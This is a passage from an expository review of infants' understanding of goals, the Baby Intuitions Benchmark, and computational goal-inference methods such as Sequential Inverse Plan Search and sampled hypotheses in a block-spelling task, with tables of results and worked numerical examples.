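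Woo and colleagues also noticed that Woodward's test is ambiguous for anyone who doesn't already know what reaching is for. A person who keeps reaching for a bear on the left might want the bear or whatever is on the left. Older infants assume the person wants the bear. Three-month-olds may consider both goals equally likely. If so, they would look equally at the two outcomes even if they understand that the reach has a goal. The researchers tested this by varying what the infants saw first, with 20 infants in the first experiment and 24 in each of the others.

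| What the infants saw first | Looking when the hand went to a different object | Looking when the hand went to a different place |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches for one object in one place | 22.0 s | 22.0 s |
| Reaches for one object in two places | 13.2 s | 9.5 s |
| Reaches for two objects in one place | 7.3 s | 13.2 s |
| The same, with the actor in a new seat for the test | 9.3 s | 15.0 s |
| A hand falling onto one object in two places | 11.4 s | 11.6 s |

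The infants were surprised when an actor who had kept reaching for the same object in different places reached for a different object. They were also surprised when an actor who had kept reaching to the same place reached somewhere else, even after he had moved and had to reach along a new path. They learned these patterns from at most 14 reaches. In the last experiment, the actor looked away while his arm dropped and the back of his hand landed on the object. The object changed colour on contact as before, but the infants formed no expectation, so they weren't simply tracking which object changed colour.

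These experiments count against the view that infants need to reach for things before they can see a reach as having a goal. But infants still have to learn that the goal of a reach is usually an object and the goal of a walk is usually a place, and their own reaching could well help with that. The last experiment changed the actor's gaze, the movement of his arm and the part of his hand that made contact all at once, so it's unclear which of these the infants relied on. Liu and Spelke leave open whether the expectation that people will act with little effort is innate, learned, or a rough early assumption that infants fill in as they find out what takes effort.

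### Which findings hold up in other laboratories

Small samples and flexible measures have made infant research hard to trust, so developmental psychologists have run the same experiment in many laboratories at once. ManyBabies, the largest of these efforts, has tested two well-known claims about infants' understanding of other people.

In 2007, Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants preferred a character who helped another up a hill to one who pushed it back down. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* describes a standardised repeat of the study in 37 laboratories on five continents. The researchers tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and included 567 in the analysis. Of these, 49.34% preferred the helper, close to the 50% expected by chance.

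This result is about whether infants prefer helpers. An infant could understand that the climber is trying to reach the top and still have no favourite among the other characters. But infants would have to understand the climber's goal to prefer helpers, so the original finding was also indirect evidence of goal understanding. Woo and colleagues cite it as such evidence, and that part of their case is now weaker.

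The other claim is about beliefs. Some early studies reported that 18-month-olds look in advance at the place where a mistaken person will search, such as where she left a toy before someone moved it. Other laboratories have since failed to reproduce this in toddlers and, in some cases, in adults. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) began with a simpler question, whether people's eye movements distinguish an agent who knows where something is from one who doesn't. The 703 adults' eye movements did, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference. Toddlers in the pilot studies had, however, looked ahead to the agent's goal.

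The study did not test false beliefs directly, and the researchers say the toddlers may have the ability but not have shown it in this task. The result fits the teleological stance but is harder to reconcile with looking-time studies, described by Woo and colleagues, in which six-month-olds took account of whether an actor had seen a second object before reaching for the first.

A third replication does concern goals. An influential 2012 study reported that after 11-month-olds see a hand grasp one of two objects, they look ahead to that object when the hand reaches again, even if the objects have swapped places. When Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues (2019) repeated the test in several laboratories for *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, infants instead looked ahead along the hand's old path. But Elsner and Adam (2021), in *Infants' Goal Prediction for Simple Action Events*, conclude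 from the wider evidence that infants in their first year can predict the goal of a simple action such as a grasp. Looking ahead is harder than reacting to an outcome, because the infant has to use the goal before the movement is over. So infants may be able to notice that someone has changed goals at a younger age than they can use goals to predict the next movement.

### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

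*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turned these experiments into a test for machines as well as infants. Each item has eight short videos of a simple shape moving around a grid, seen from above, then one ending that fits the earlier behaviour and one that doesn't. A program's "surprise" is its prediction error or a similar measure. The program scores a point when its surprise is higher for the ending that doesn't fit, so guessing gives 50%.

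*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) compared 11-month-olds, who watched some of the videos over video calls, with three neural networks. Two of the networks predicted the agent's next move, and the third predicted the next frame of video. All three had trained on thousands of similar videos in which nothing unexpected happened. *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions* (Hein and Diepold, 2023) later tested a video transformer, a network that learns which parts of earlier frames matter for predicting the next one. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) used a form of inverse planning. The table gives each model's percentage accuracy beside the infants' reactions.

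| What should cause surprise | 11-month-olds | Three early networks | Video transformer | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent goes for the other object after the two swap places | Surprised | 26.3–48.3 | 82.1 | 99.7 |
| The familiar agent, rather than a new one, switches objects | No reliable difference | 48.2–50.3 | 49.1 | 99.2 |
| The agent switches objects while its usual one is still accessible | No reliable difference | 74.0–81.6 | 89.8 | 99.7 |
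| The agent keeps making a detour after the obstacle has gone | Surprised | 95.3–99.5 | 98.3 | 95.8 |
| A previously efficient agent, rather than an inefficient one, makes a detour | Saw a different comparison | 50.1–73.8 | 29.5 | 96.6 |
| The agent fetches a key it no longer needs | No reliable difference | 67.0–79.9 | 92.6 | 98.5 |

The infants succeeded at two tasks, abstract versions of Woodward's and Gergely's experiments. Stojnić and colleagues found both effects in a first sample and again in a second, preregistered one. In the second sample, the efficiency result was fairly clear (p = 0.008), but the result for objects only just passed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.049). These results, from displays with no hands, faces or toys, modestly support the original findings.

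Where infants showed no difference, the display may be the reason. The barriers moved between the earlier videos and the test, so infants may have thought the agent was in a different place. The key was also a tool they had never used. In the task with an inefficient agent, infants saw that agent take either a direct path or another detour. They didn't look reliably longer at the detour (p = 0.119), but their reaction wasn't reliably different from their reaction to an efficient agent either. Stojnić and colleagues take this to mean that infants expect efficiency from everyone by default. The data also allow the weaker conclusion that the experiment didn't settle what infants expect of an inefficient agent.

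The correct answers come from the research literature, and 11-month-olds' responses didn't match them on most of the tasks. A model with a perfect score therefore matches psychologists' theory of infants, but doesn't necessarily behave like an infant. None of the three early networks resembled infants much, though. When Stojnić and colleagues compared patterns of surprise across the six tasks, a dummy model whose surprise was always zero came closer to the infants than any of the networks did.

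The networks did well at predicting efficient movement but poorly at predicting goals. One scored only 26.3% when the objects swapped places because it had learned to predict that the agent would return to the same spot. The video transformer did much better on that task, but Hein and Diepold traced some of its other answers to quirks of the training videos. The key was always right next to the agent in those videos. In about 47% of the test cases, the transformer at least partly predicted that the agent's first step would take it to the key, even though the key was usually far away.

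For each agent, the Bayesian model estimates which objects the agent tends to choose and how reliably it takes the best path (β). The model assumes that in every video the agent picks a goal according to its tastes, among the objects it can reach, and then plans a route. It works backwards from the agent's movements to update both estimates. It rates an ending as implausible if the inferred goal shifts sharply, if the agent suddenly seems more or less efficient, or if the movement makes little sense under any goal.

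Suppose the model starts as if the agent had already chosen each of two objects once. After the agent chooses the blue object eight more times, the model gives blue a probability of (1 + 8) / (2 + 8), or 0.9, for the next video. If the agent then heads for the red object, the probability of blue falls from 0.9 to almost zero, and the size of that shift is the model's surprise.

The comparison is uneven because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave their model the exact positions of the agent, walls and objects, while the networks had to extract the information they needed from video. The researchers also used synthetic examples to tune the weights that turn surprise into a plausibility score. They report that a variant that first converted 3D scenes into symbols did similarly well on a related version of the benchmark. Stojnić and colleagues argue that identifying agents and objects in video is itself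 a hard part of the problem.

Networks have since narrowed the gap. *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) combines a transformer with a graph network, which represents a scene as a set of linked things. The system beat earlier results on three of the benchmark's five task groups, by up to 48.9%, and it could attach a preference to a particular agent, which the earlier networks could not. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) reviews this work and describes another set of tasks, from 2024, on which neural networks still had trouble attributing goals.

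These networks are tiny by 2026 standards. Hein and Diepold's transformer has about 772,000 parameters and learned only from the benchmark's own videos. The scores help compare ways of building a learner from scratch, but they don't measure how well a current general-purpose model would do.

### What a built-in assumption saves

For engineers, the useful lesson is that built-in assumptions can reduce the number of observations a model needs. The Bayesian model needed eight videos to learn an agent's preferences because its designers had built in the assumptions that agents want objects and avoid effort. Networks without those assumptions were trained on thousands of videos and often learned the wrong thing.

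Woo and colleagues' case of the bear on the left can show how much evidence the infants' assumption saves. Suppose one observer starts out 95% sure that reaches are about objects, while another gives objects and places equal odds. Each informative reach, meaning one made after the toys have moved, is nine times as likely under the correct explanation as under the wrong one. If the person wants the bear, the first observer is already 95% sure before seeing an informative reach, while the second needs two to become at least that sure (going from 50% to 90% and then 99%). If the person instead wants whatever is on the left, the second observer again needs two, but the first needs three and would have handed over the wrong toy in the meantime.

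A strong assumption therefore helps an observer if it is usually right and the observer can still give it up. An observer that is 100% sure of a wrong assumption will never correct it, however many reaches it sees. Preparing the observer also takes work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that someone has to design a model of the environment and of how people act in it, and that this gets harder as the environment becomes more realistic and the goals more complex.

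Liu and Spelke's third experiment suggests a further refinement, which is to let expected efficiency change with the situation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model treats efficiency as a trait of the agent, so an agent that has wandered for eight videos should keep wandering. But the six-month-olds, who had watched a ball jump for no reason, expected it to jump efficiently as soon as a barrier stood in its way. A household robot could likewise stop assuming efficiency while someone drifts around the kitchen on the phone, then go back to assuming that she takes the shortest route once she starts to cook.

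## Modelling others as planners who think only a little

Inverse planning takes a lot of computation, largely because the observer works out a complete plan for every candidate goal. People seldom have a complete plan. Someone trying a new recipe may read two steps, start chopping, and only later discover that the oven should have been on. An observer who assumes that others plan a few steps at a time can also plan only a few steps ahead when inferring their goals. With four possible moves at each step, there are 1,048,576 ten-step sequences but only 64 three-step ones.

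Some evidence supports the assumption that people plan only a little. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) cites a 2012 experiment by Quentin Huys and colleagues, in which models that stopped searching early explained people's choices better than one that searched to the end. It also cites evidence that the same person looks further ahead at some moments than at others. People may also save effort by planning with a simplified picture of the situation, an idea that *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) builds on.

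### A planner with a budget

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) turned this assumption into an algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. SIPS relies on a simulated agent that examines a limited number of states, its budget, and then carries out whatever partial plan it has found. The agent plans again only when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The budget is set by repeated random draws. Each draw adds one state with probability q, and the drawing stops after r failures. With the settings the researchers used to generate test data (r = 2 and q = 0.95), the average budget is 38 states.

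The agent searches with a noisy version of A*, a standard planning method. For each state it could examine next, A* adds the cost of getting there, c, to a rough guess of the remaining distance to the goal, h. Ordinary A* always examines the state with the lowest total, f = c + h. The simulated agent picks state *s* with a probability that depends on the total:

P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s) / γ)

A higher γ (gamma) makes the search more random. At γ = 0.5, a state with a total of 10 is about seven times as likely to come next as a state with a total of 11. At γ = 0.1, it is about 22,000 times as likely. The guess h can also mislead the agent. In a maze with locked doors, the researchers used a grid distance that ignores the doors, so the agent may set off towards a gem without the key it will need.

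### Sequential Inverse Plan Search, step by step

The observer runs a particle filter, an algorithm that keeps a small weighted set of hypotheses and updates it with each observation. Each hypothesis, or particle, combines a goal with a partial plan for reaching it.

1. Draw the particles' goals from the prior. Give each particle an empty plan and a weight of 1.
2. When a new observation arrives, apply the last action in each particle's plan to predict the current state.
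3. Check whether the plan already includes an action for that state. If it does, leave it alone. If it doesn't, draw a budget, search from that state and add the result to the plan.
4. Read the next action off the plan, ready for the next round.
5. Multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the observation, given the predicted state.
6. If a few particles hold most of the weight, copy those and drop the light ones before the next round.
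7. After this pruning, try changing some particles. One kind of change switches a particle to a goal near the agent's current position, which can bring back a goal that the algorithm dropped too early. Another finds roughly where the particle's plan parted from the agent's real path and replans from there. An acceptance rule keeps these changes from distorting the posterior.
8. Add up the weights for each goal and divide by the total to get the posterior.

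Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten particles want tea and ten want coffee, and that all their plans begin with filling the kettle and switching it on. While the friend does this, the observer does no new planning and the weights stay equal. Then the plans run out and the observer extends all twenty. Eight of the tea plans now lead to the tea tin, as does one coffee plan that came from a poor search. The friend goes to the tin. If that observation has a probability of 0.95 under a plan that predicted it and 0.05 under any other, the tea particles have a total weight of 8 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.05 = 7.7 and the coffee particles 1.4. The posterior for tea is 7.7 / 9.1, or 0.85.

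Step 3 saves computation because the observer never works out what the friend would do in the many states she doesn't come near. *Goal inference with Rao-Blackwellized Particle Filters* (2025) reduces the work further for agents moving through space. Each particle still stands for one possible goal, but the method replaces some of the random sampling with a formula (a Kalman filter) that estimates the agent's position.

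### How fast and how accurate

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with ordinary inverse planning, which used value iteration and the Boltzmann rule. Most of their test worlds were too big for value iteration to cover fully, so they let it sample up to 250,000 states. As a benchmark, they also ran a version that was given in advance the states the agent would visit, which would be impossible with live behaviour. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the path, and the average computing time per step.

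| Task | Goals | States | SIPS | Value iteration | Value iteration, path known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi passenger | 3 | 125 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.16 s | 86%, 0.12 s |
| Fetching a gem from behind locked doors | 3 | about 10⁵ | 74%, 0.86 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Spelling a word with blocks | 5 | about 10⁵ | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | about 10³⁰ | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

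On the three larger tasks, SIPS was between 15 and 180 times faster than value iteration, which did no better than guessing on two of them. In the taxi world, which is small enough to plan completely, value iteration was faster and more accurate. Shallow planning therefore helps only when full planning is infeasible. Even then, 28 seconds per step is too slow to infer someone's goals in real time.

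The test paths also gave SIPS an advantage, because the inefficient ones came from the same kind of simulated agent that SIPS assumes. The researchers checked whether this mattered by testing SIPS on paths from five people. It ranked the true goal first in 79% of cases in the maze with doors and 73% in the spelling task, so it doesn't depend on people planning exactly as it assumes.

SIPS was designed for people who change course or fail. In one maze, an agent that wants the blue gem picks up a key, moves on, then turns back for a second key it needs. SIPS rates the yellow gem as the more likely goal at first, then switches to blue when the agent turns back. The Boltzmann observer still rates yellow as more likely, because it models agents as acting with random noise, which makes them fairly likely to undo their own steps. In another maze, the agent uses its key on the first door on the way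 to the blue gem, without first collecting the two more keys it needs. SIPS identifies blue as the goal as the door opens, although the agent can no longer get there. Some earlier plan-recognition methods couldn't have made this inference, since they assumed every goal is achievable.

In a pilot study with eight people and ten paths, SIPS's guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with people's average guesses, compared with 0.51 for the value-iteration observer that was given the path.

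### Working out how far someone looks ahead

SIPS assumes a typical range of planning budgets. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) instead infers both the agent's budget and its rewards from behaviour. In the paper's illustration, an agent usually prefers an orange star to a blue one, but goes to the blue star when the route to the orange one is hard to find. Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability of a choice depends on how good it is, not on how hard that is to discover, so an observer using the rule could conclude that the agent's tastes had changed. An observer who infers a small planning budget can give the agent a hint about the route.

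Many search methods can stop at any time with a usable answer. With such a method, the observer doesn't have to repeat the search for every possible budget, because a search of 20 steps produces the answers for budgets of 1 to 19 along the way.

In simulated mazes, this method predicted 44% of the next moves of agents that looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model, but those agents followed the method's own assumptions. On human chess games, it predicted about 44.2% of moves, and a rival search model predicted 43.8%. Although that gap is small, the inferred budgets were informative, since they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed.

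### Guessing from a single glance

Sometimes an observer sees no actions at all. An observer who glances at someone standing beside the fridge with a mug in her hand can often guess what she is doing. To do so, the observer has to consider where she came from as well as where she might be going.

In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) calculate how probable an agent's observed position is under each goal by averaging over possible journeys. Journeys that miss the position contribute zero, and the rest contribute in inverse proportion to their length, because the observer could have glanced at the agent at any moment along the way.

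Michael Lopez-Brau and colleagues had earlier done this by simulating whole journeys and discarding those that missed the observed position. They used more than 300,000 journeys per goal for a room of 7 by 7 squares with two doors. Chandra and colleagues start from the observed position, so every journey passes through it. They simulate one path forwards to the goal and another backwards to a possible starting point. The idea comes from computer graphics, where programs trace light backwards from the camera because most rays that leave a lamp never reach the camera.

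When the algorithm steps backwards, it favours earlier positions from which the agent would probably have moved to the current one, then adjusts the weights to cancel the resulting bias. After each step, it randomly either stops or goes further into the past. It plans with A*, and only from the states it visits.

Ten samples per goal were enough for similar results, a 30,000-fold reduction in samples, though not necessarily in running time. The figure overstates the gain in the small room, where the older method's average error with ten samples was already only 0.063, compared with 0.026 for the new one. Both errors are measured against the new method's answer from 1,000 samples. The gap was larger in a puzzle with keys and doors, where the errors were 0.41 and 0.11. For interpreting a half-finished word made of blocks, they were 0.99 and 0.36, so with ten samples the new method was still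 some way from its 1,000-sample answer.

Its answers correlated strongly with people's in experiments with 200 participants each. In the blocks experiment, participants looked at the blocks left behind when a fire alarm had supposedly interrupted someone's spelling, and judged which ones the person had touched.

### When an action looks inefficient

A detour may be a mistake. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) added two kinds of mistake to the SIPS agent. It sometimes performs an action it didn't plan, and it can briefly confuse its goal with a similar one. They then showed people videos of agents making such mistakes. In one, an agent stacks blocks to spell "paer". Participants guessed that it wanted "pear", while a Boltzmann observer gave a higher probability to "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

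The full model's correlation with people's average guesses was 0.87 in the maze with doors (18 people) and 0.86 in the spelling task (27 people). The Boltzmann model did about as well when the agent took only one or two false steps, so the full model helps mainly with larger errors. The researchers also asked each person whether the agent had made a mistake in the last two videos they watched. When there was one, 81% of people noticed it in the maze and 70% in the spelling task. But in the spelling task they correctly identified unplanned actions only 20% of the time, so people can apparently allow for a mistake without being able to report it.

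Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *Beyond rationality*, found that observers quickly learn how a particular agent tends to move and allow for it when they interpret the agent's actions. When participants explained movements in their own words, how readily they gave a superfluous movement a purpose depended on how efficient it was for that agent, regardless of the path's length. If someone always weaves about, walking 12 metres to cover 10, another 12-metre walk needs no explanation. The same walk by someone who normally goes straight suggests that she wanted something along the way.

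The movement itself can also be the goal, as in dancing. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, showed people a cartoon character called Tim who jumped, slid left and back, jumped, and slid right and back. For 26 participants, the scene included coloured balls and boxes, and all of them said that Tim was sorting the balls. Another 102 saw the same movements in an empty space, and 50 of them said that he simply intended to make those movements. Of the people who gave only this kind of explanation, 36 out of 43 expected the left-right pattern to continue. Among those who thought he wanted something outside himself, such as a view over a wall, 15 out of 26 did, which is no better than chance. In a second experiment, 14 of 30 people took the movements to be the goal when Tim moved by himself, but none of 30 did when a machine moved him while he slept.

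Schachner and Carey explain this with Bayes' rule. Every movement fits the goal of making exactly that movement, but there are so many possible goals of this kind that each has a tiny prior. Suppose that sorting balls has a prior of 0.3 and gives Tim's movements a probability of 0.5, while the goal of doing this particular dance makes them certain but has a prior of 0.0001. Sorting is then 1,500 times as probable as the dance. Without the balls, no goal beyond the movements themselves makes them at all likely, so the dance can be the most probable explanation despite its low prior.

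The right help depends on which explanation is true. Someone who has forgotten a key would like to be told, but someone who is dancing doesn't need directions across the room.

### The work that remains

Shallow planning mainly reduces computation, but it can also reduce how much behaviour the observer has to see. A quarter of the way through the spelling task, SIPS gave the true word a probability of 0.47 on average, while both versions of value iteration gave it 0.20, the same as a random guess among five words. SIPS puts the randomness into planning instead of into each action, so a few actions that fit one plan are strong evidence for that plan.

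Neither SIPS nor the snapshot method reduces the preparation needed. Someone still has to list the goals and write a simulator of the environment that specifies when each action is possible and what it does. The model of the agent also has to be built carefully, because a systematic error in it can lead to wrong conclusions about what the person wants. In the spelling task, SIPS's accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when simulated agents used a cruder estimate of distance than SIPS assumed, though this was partly because those agents behaved more randomly.

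Language models can now do some of this writing. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turned written instructions and pictures into a simulator and a list of possible goals. An extended version of SIPS, which goes back to Boltzmann noise in the agent's actions, then did the inference. On the food-truck scenarios, its results correlated with people's ratings at 0.80 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires. Baker and colleagues' hand-written model had done about as well on beliefs and better on desires. When Gemini wrote the same simulator but estimated the answers itself instead of using SIPS, the correlations fell to 0.03 for beliefs and 0.19 for desires.

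The system could also adapt to new rules. When the instructions for a maze changed so that a key could open more than one door, both people and the system began to consider a gem that had seemed an unlikely goal. But the system handled only grid worlds, which it read one square at a time, and the researchers had to spell out every available action and even mention that people can't walk through buildings.

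## Guessing a few plausible goals, then testing them

Considering each goal takes less computation when the observer plans only a few steps ahead, but outside the laboratory nobody gives the observer a short list of goals to choose from. The full list can be very long. For example, nine to eleven lettered blocks can spell about 150 to 800 English words.

People may cope by thinking of only a few possibilities. *Where do hypotheses come from?* (Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman, 2016) points out that people reason roughly as Bayes' rule recommends when given the possible explanations, but make systematic errors when they have to come up with explanations themselves. It suggests that people sample a few explanations at random, favoring the more probable ones. With unlimited samples, this would give the same answer as Bayes' rule, but people have limited time and memory. *Grounding compositional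 hypothesis generation in specific instances* (2018) makes the related proposal that people learning rules build candidate rules from the examples in front of them, instead of sampling from all possible rules.

### Completing a half-finished goal

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* applies this idea to goals. Many goals have parts, called subgoals in the paper, that tend to go together. Boiling water often goes with adding tea, so an observer who sees a boiling kettle can think of tea without considering every reason to be in a kitchen.

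The researchers tested the idea in Block Words, a version of the block-spelling game. A partly built word is a subgoal, and the observer can complete it much as a phone completes a half-typed message. The model completes words using statistics on which letters tend to follow which in English words. Looking up a completion takes about the same time regardless of how many words there are.

The model also has to select which letters to complete. It normally starts with the tower the agent has just added to. If that tower doesn't look like part of a word, the agent may have been moving a block to reach the one underneath, so the model tries words that use the uncovered block.

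These guesses then go into SIPS, the particle filter with a short-sighted planner from the previous section. After each action, the combined model does the following, where N is the number of guesses it can keep:

1. Propose N new words, based on the latest action and the current position of the blocks.
2. For each new word, simulate the agent's planning from the beginning, and work out how probable all its actions so far would be if that word were the goal.
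3. Give each new word a weight, using the formula below.
4. Multiply the weight of each older guess by the probability of the latest action.
5. Draw N guesses from the combined list, with heavier ones more likely to be drawn, and merge any duplicates.

The weight of a new word is

weight = P(word) × P(actions so far | word) / Q(word | latest action and position)

The top of the fraction is the prior times the likelihood, as in ordinary inverse planning. Q is the probability that the model would propose this word at this point. Dividing by Q, which statisticians call importance weighting, corrects for how the guesses were generated. Without it, a word that comes to mind easily would get too much weight, because it would appear on the list more often and each appearance would count in full.

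### Is it still "pink"?

The researchers illustrate the method with an agent that has just put *i* on top of *n* and *k*, which brings the word *pink* to mind. Then the agent puts *t* on top of *p*. An agent that wanted *pink* would have no reason to cover the *p*, but someone judging only by the letters would still think *pink* likely, since *p* is a good way to complete *ink*.

The numbers here are invented, because the paper gives none for this example. Suppose there is also a *w* block with the *t* sitting on it, and the model has proposed *pink* and *wink*. *Pink* is twice as common a word as *wink*, but the model is four times as likely to propose it. Building either word starts with *ink*, so the actions so far have the same probability, 0.5, under each.

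Suppose the agent has three possible moves. It can put *p* on the *ink* tower, put *t* on *p*, or put *t* on the table. If it wants *pink*, finishing the word after starting with these moves takes 1, 3 and 2 moves in total, respectively. If it wants *wink*, the totals are 4, 2 and 2. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the probability of putting *t* on *p* is 0.09 for *pink* and 0.47 for *wink*.

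| | *pink* | *wink* |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Probability of being proposed (Q) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weight when proposed | 0.002 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.0025 | 0.001 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 0.005 |
| Probability of putting *t* on *p* | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| New weight | 0.00023 | 0.00234 |
| Share of the total | 0.09 | 0.91 |

*Wink* is the rarer word, but it starts with twice the weight of *pink* because the model proposes it less often. Over many rounds, the model would propose *pink* four times for every *wink*, so *pink* would have twice the total weight, matching their priors. With only one copy of each, the shares are a rough estimate.

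If the model now draws two guesses in proportion to these weights, there is an 83% chance that both will be *wink*, which would eliminate *pink*. The full algorithm would also have drawn guesses after the previous move and would add new guesses after this move.

### What people guessed

The researchers showed each of 100 people 8 of 16 scenarios, so 50 people saw each scenario. The video paused several times, and participants typed any words of three to eight letters they thought the agent might be spelling. They could also delete earlier guesses. A correct guess earned ten cents divided by the number of words on the participant's list, which discouraged long lists. The researchers excluded 175 of the 800 responses because the participants never changed their guesses or never deleted any.

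They compared people's guesses with those of the combined model and two alternatives. One alternative, exact inference, tested every word the blocks could spell, which was 145 to 807 words depending on the scenario. The other guessed words from the letters without testing them.

The similarity measure runs from 0, for no words in common, to 1, for identical guesses with identical probabilities. Two people who each list two words and share one would score 0.33. The table shows the overlap with people's average guesses, using two samples for each of the guessing models. The column for people compares one random half of the participants with the other.

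| Type of scenario | People | Combined model | Exact inference | Guessing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the letters works well | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Some obvious completions would be irrational | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| The first moves are misleading | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| The word is long or uncommon | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| All scenarios | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.30 |

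The combined model is closest to people in every row, though not by much. Its lead is biggest where some obvious completions would be irrational, as with *pink*. In one of these scenarios, the agent was spelling *stake* and put *m* on top of *f*. People and both models that plan then favoured *take* over *make* and *fake*, while the model that only guesses still ranked *make* first. Across these scenarios, people gave the true word an average probability of 0.18, compared with 0.13 to 0.16 for guessing alone, which suggests that people check their guesses against the actions.

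The overlap doesn't show how many guesses people consider. The combined model scored about the same with two samples (0.35) as with anything from 5 to 50 (about 0.34), and the researchers had chosen its settings to fit these same responses. The spread of the answers is more informative, because people disagreed with one another about as much as separate runs of the model do when it keeps only two guesses. Exact inference gives the same answer every time, so it can't explain disagreement unless people start with different assumptions. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026), a formal account of mindreading, also has observers generate a few candidate explanations and filter them, but its observers either adopt an explanation or don't, without grading it.

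People also expected a wider range of words than ordinary text would suggest. The model matched people better when its prior and proposals used flattened word frequencies, which made common words less dominant. With raw frequencies, its overlap with people fell from 0.35 to 0.21. People presumably know that word games use odd words. A proposer that has learned from one setting can therefore be badly tuned for another.

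Considering fewer words made inference much faster. On a laptop, exact inference took 7.3 seconds per action and gave the true word an average probability of 0.153. The combined model with 20 samples took 0.44 seconds and gave it 0.173. Exact inference can be less accurate than an approximation if its assumptions about word frequencies and planning are wrong. With two samples, the combined model took 0.08 seconds and was just as accurate on average, but the probability it gave the true word varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.22. Two samples may describe how one person guesses, but an assistant that has to be reliable would do better with 20, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.07.

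Guessing alone took at most three thousandths of a second and scored about 0.145. Whether testing is worth the extra effort depends on how hard the observer finds planning and how much a right answer is worth. The researchers calculate that testing is worthwhile across a wide range of planning difficulty, but that an observer who finds planning hard enough should just guess.

### Garden paths

A garden-path sentence leads the reader towards the wrong reading. In "The old man the boat", most people read "man" as a noun and have to start again when they reach "the boat". Actions can mislead in the same way if the first few suggest one goal but turn out to be preparation for another.

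In one Block Words scenario, the agent was spelling *mother*, but its early moves suggested *tom*, *atom* and *custom*. When later moves began to point to *her* and *other*, people still gave a lot of weight to *atom* and *custom*. The combined model with two samples did too, and its overlap with people at that point was 0.43. The model that only guesses had already dropped both words, because it doesn't keep its earlier guesses, and its overlap was 0.23. The overlap for exact inference was 0.25.

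Errors like these help distinguish the three accounts, which predict different mistakes. An observer who considers every word always has *mother* as an option, and can switch to it as soon as the actions favour it. One who only completes the latest letters will change guesses too readily. One who keeps a short list and tests it will stay with the early guesses until a better one happens to come up.

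The evidence shows only a difference of degree, though, because exact inference also had *atom* and *custom* among its five most likely words at that point. In the misleading scenarios, people were no less accurate than exact inference. Both gave the true word an average probability of about 0.11, but they favoured different wrong words. Some of the stickiness could also come from the game, because participants had to delete their old guesses by hand and some may not have bothered.

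Research on reading supports the same mechanism. Levy, Reali and Griffiths (2008) modelled sentence comprehension with a particle filter that keeps a limited number of interpretations. In their model, a reader who loses the correct interpretation before the end of the sentence gets stuck. Maina-Kilaas and Levy (2026), in *Algorithmic Consequences of Particle Filters for Sentence Processing*, proved that keeping only a few interpretations makes garden-path sentences harder on average even for readers who don't get stuck, and that the difficulty grows with the length of the ambiguous stretch.

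The second result is surprising because the proof assumes that the extra words carry no information. Repeated drawing causes the effect. Suppose a reader keeps two readings, each drawn with a 0.2 probability of being correct. The chance that neither is correct is 64% (0.8 × 0.8). If the reader then draws two from those two, with replacement, the chance that the correct reading is missing rises to 72%, and after another draw to 76%. Averaged over many readers, the correct reading still makes up 20% of the list, but more and more readers have lost it, and they have the most trouble when the sentence ends. The effect shrinks as the list gets longer, and a reader who kept every reading wouldn't show it.

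Maina-Kilaas and Levy proved what such a model predicts but did not test the predictions on readers. They note that estimates based on language models, which have no explicit list of interpretations, understate how hard garden-path sentences are to read. A similar test for goal inference would add uninformative moves to the misleading part of an action sequence and measure whether people take longer to change their minds.

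The combined model can recover a lost goal because it proposes new ones after every action. With more samples, it mostly avoids the garden paths that people fall for. The researchers suggest that people may look for new goals only some of the time, perhaps when their current guesses stop working.

### Goals that people make up

Every goal in Block Words is a dictionary word, but people also invent goals. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, mention a man who set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. They asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys, and collected 98. They then translated each game into a short program that scores a player's actions. One program might add a point each time the player throws a ball from the rug into the bin.

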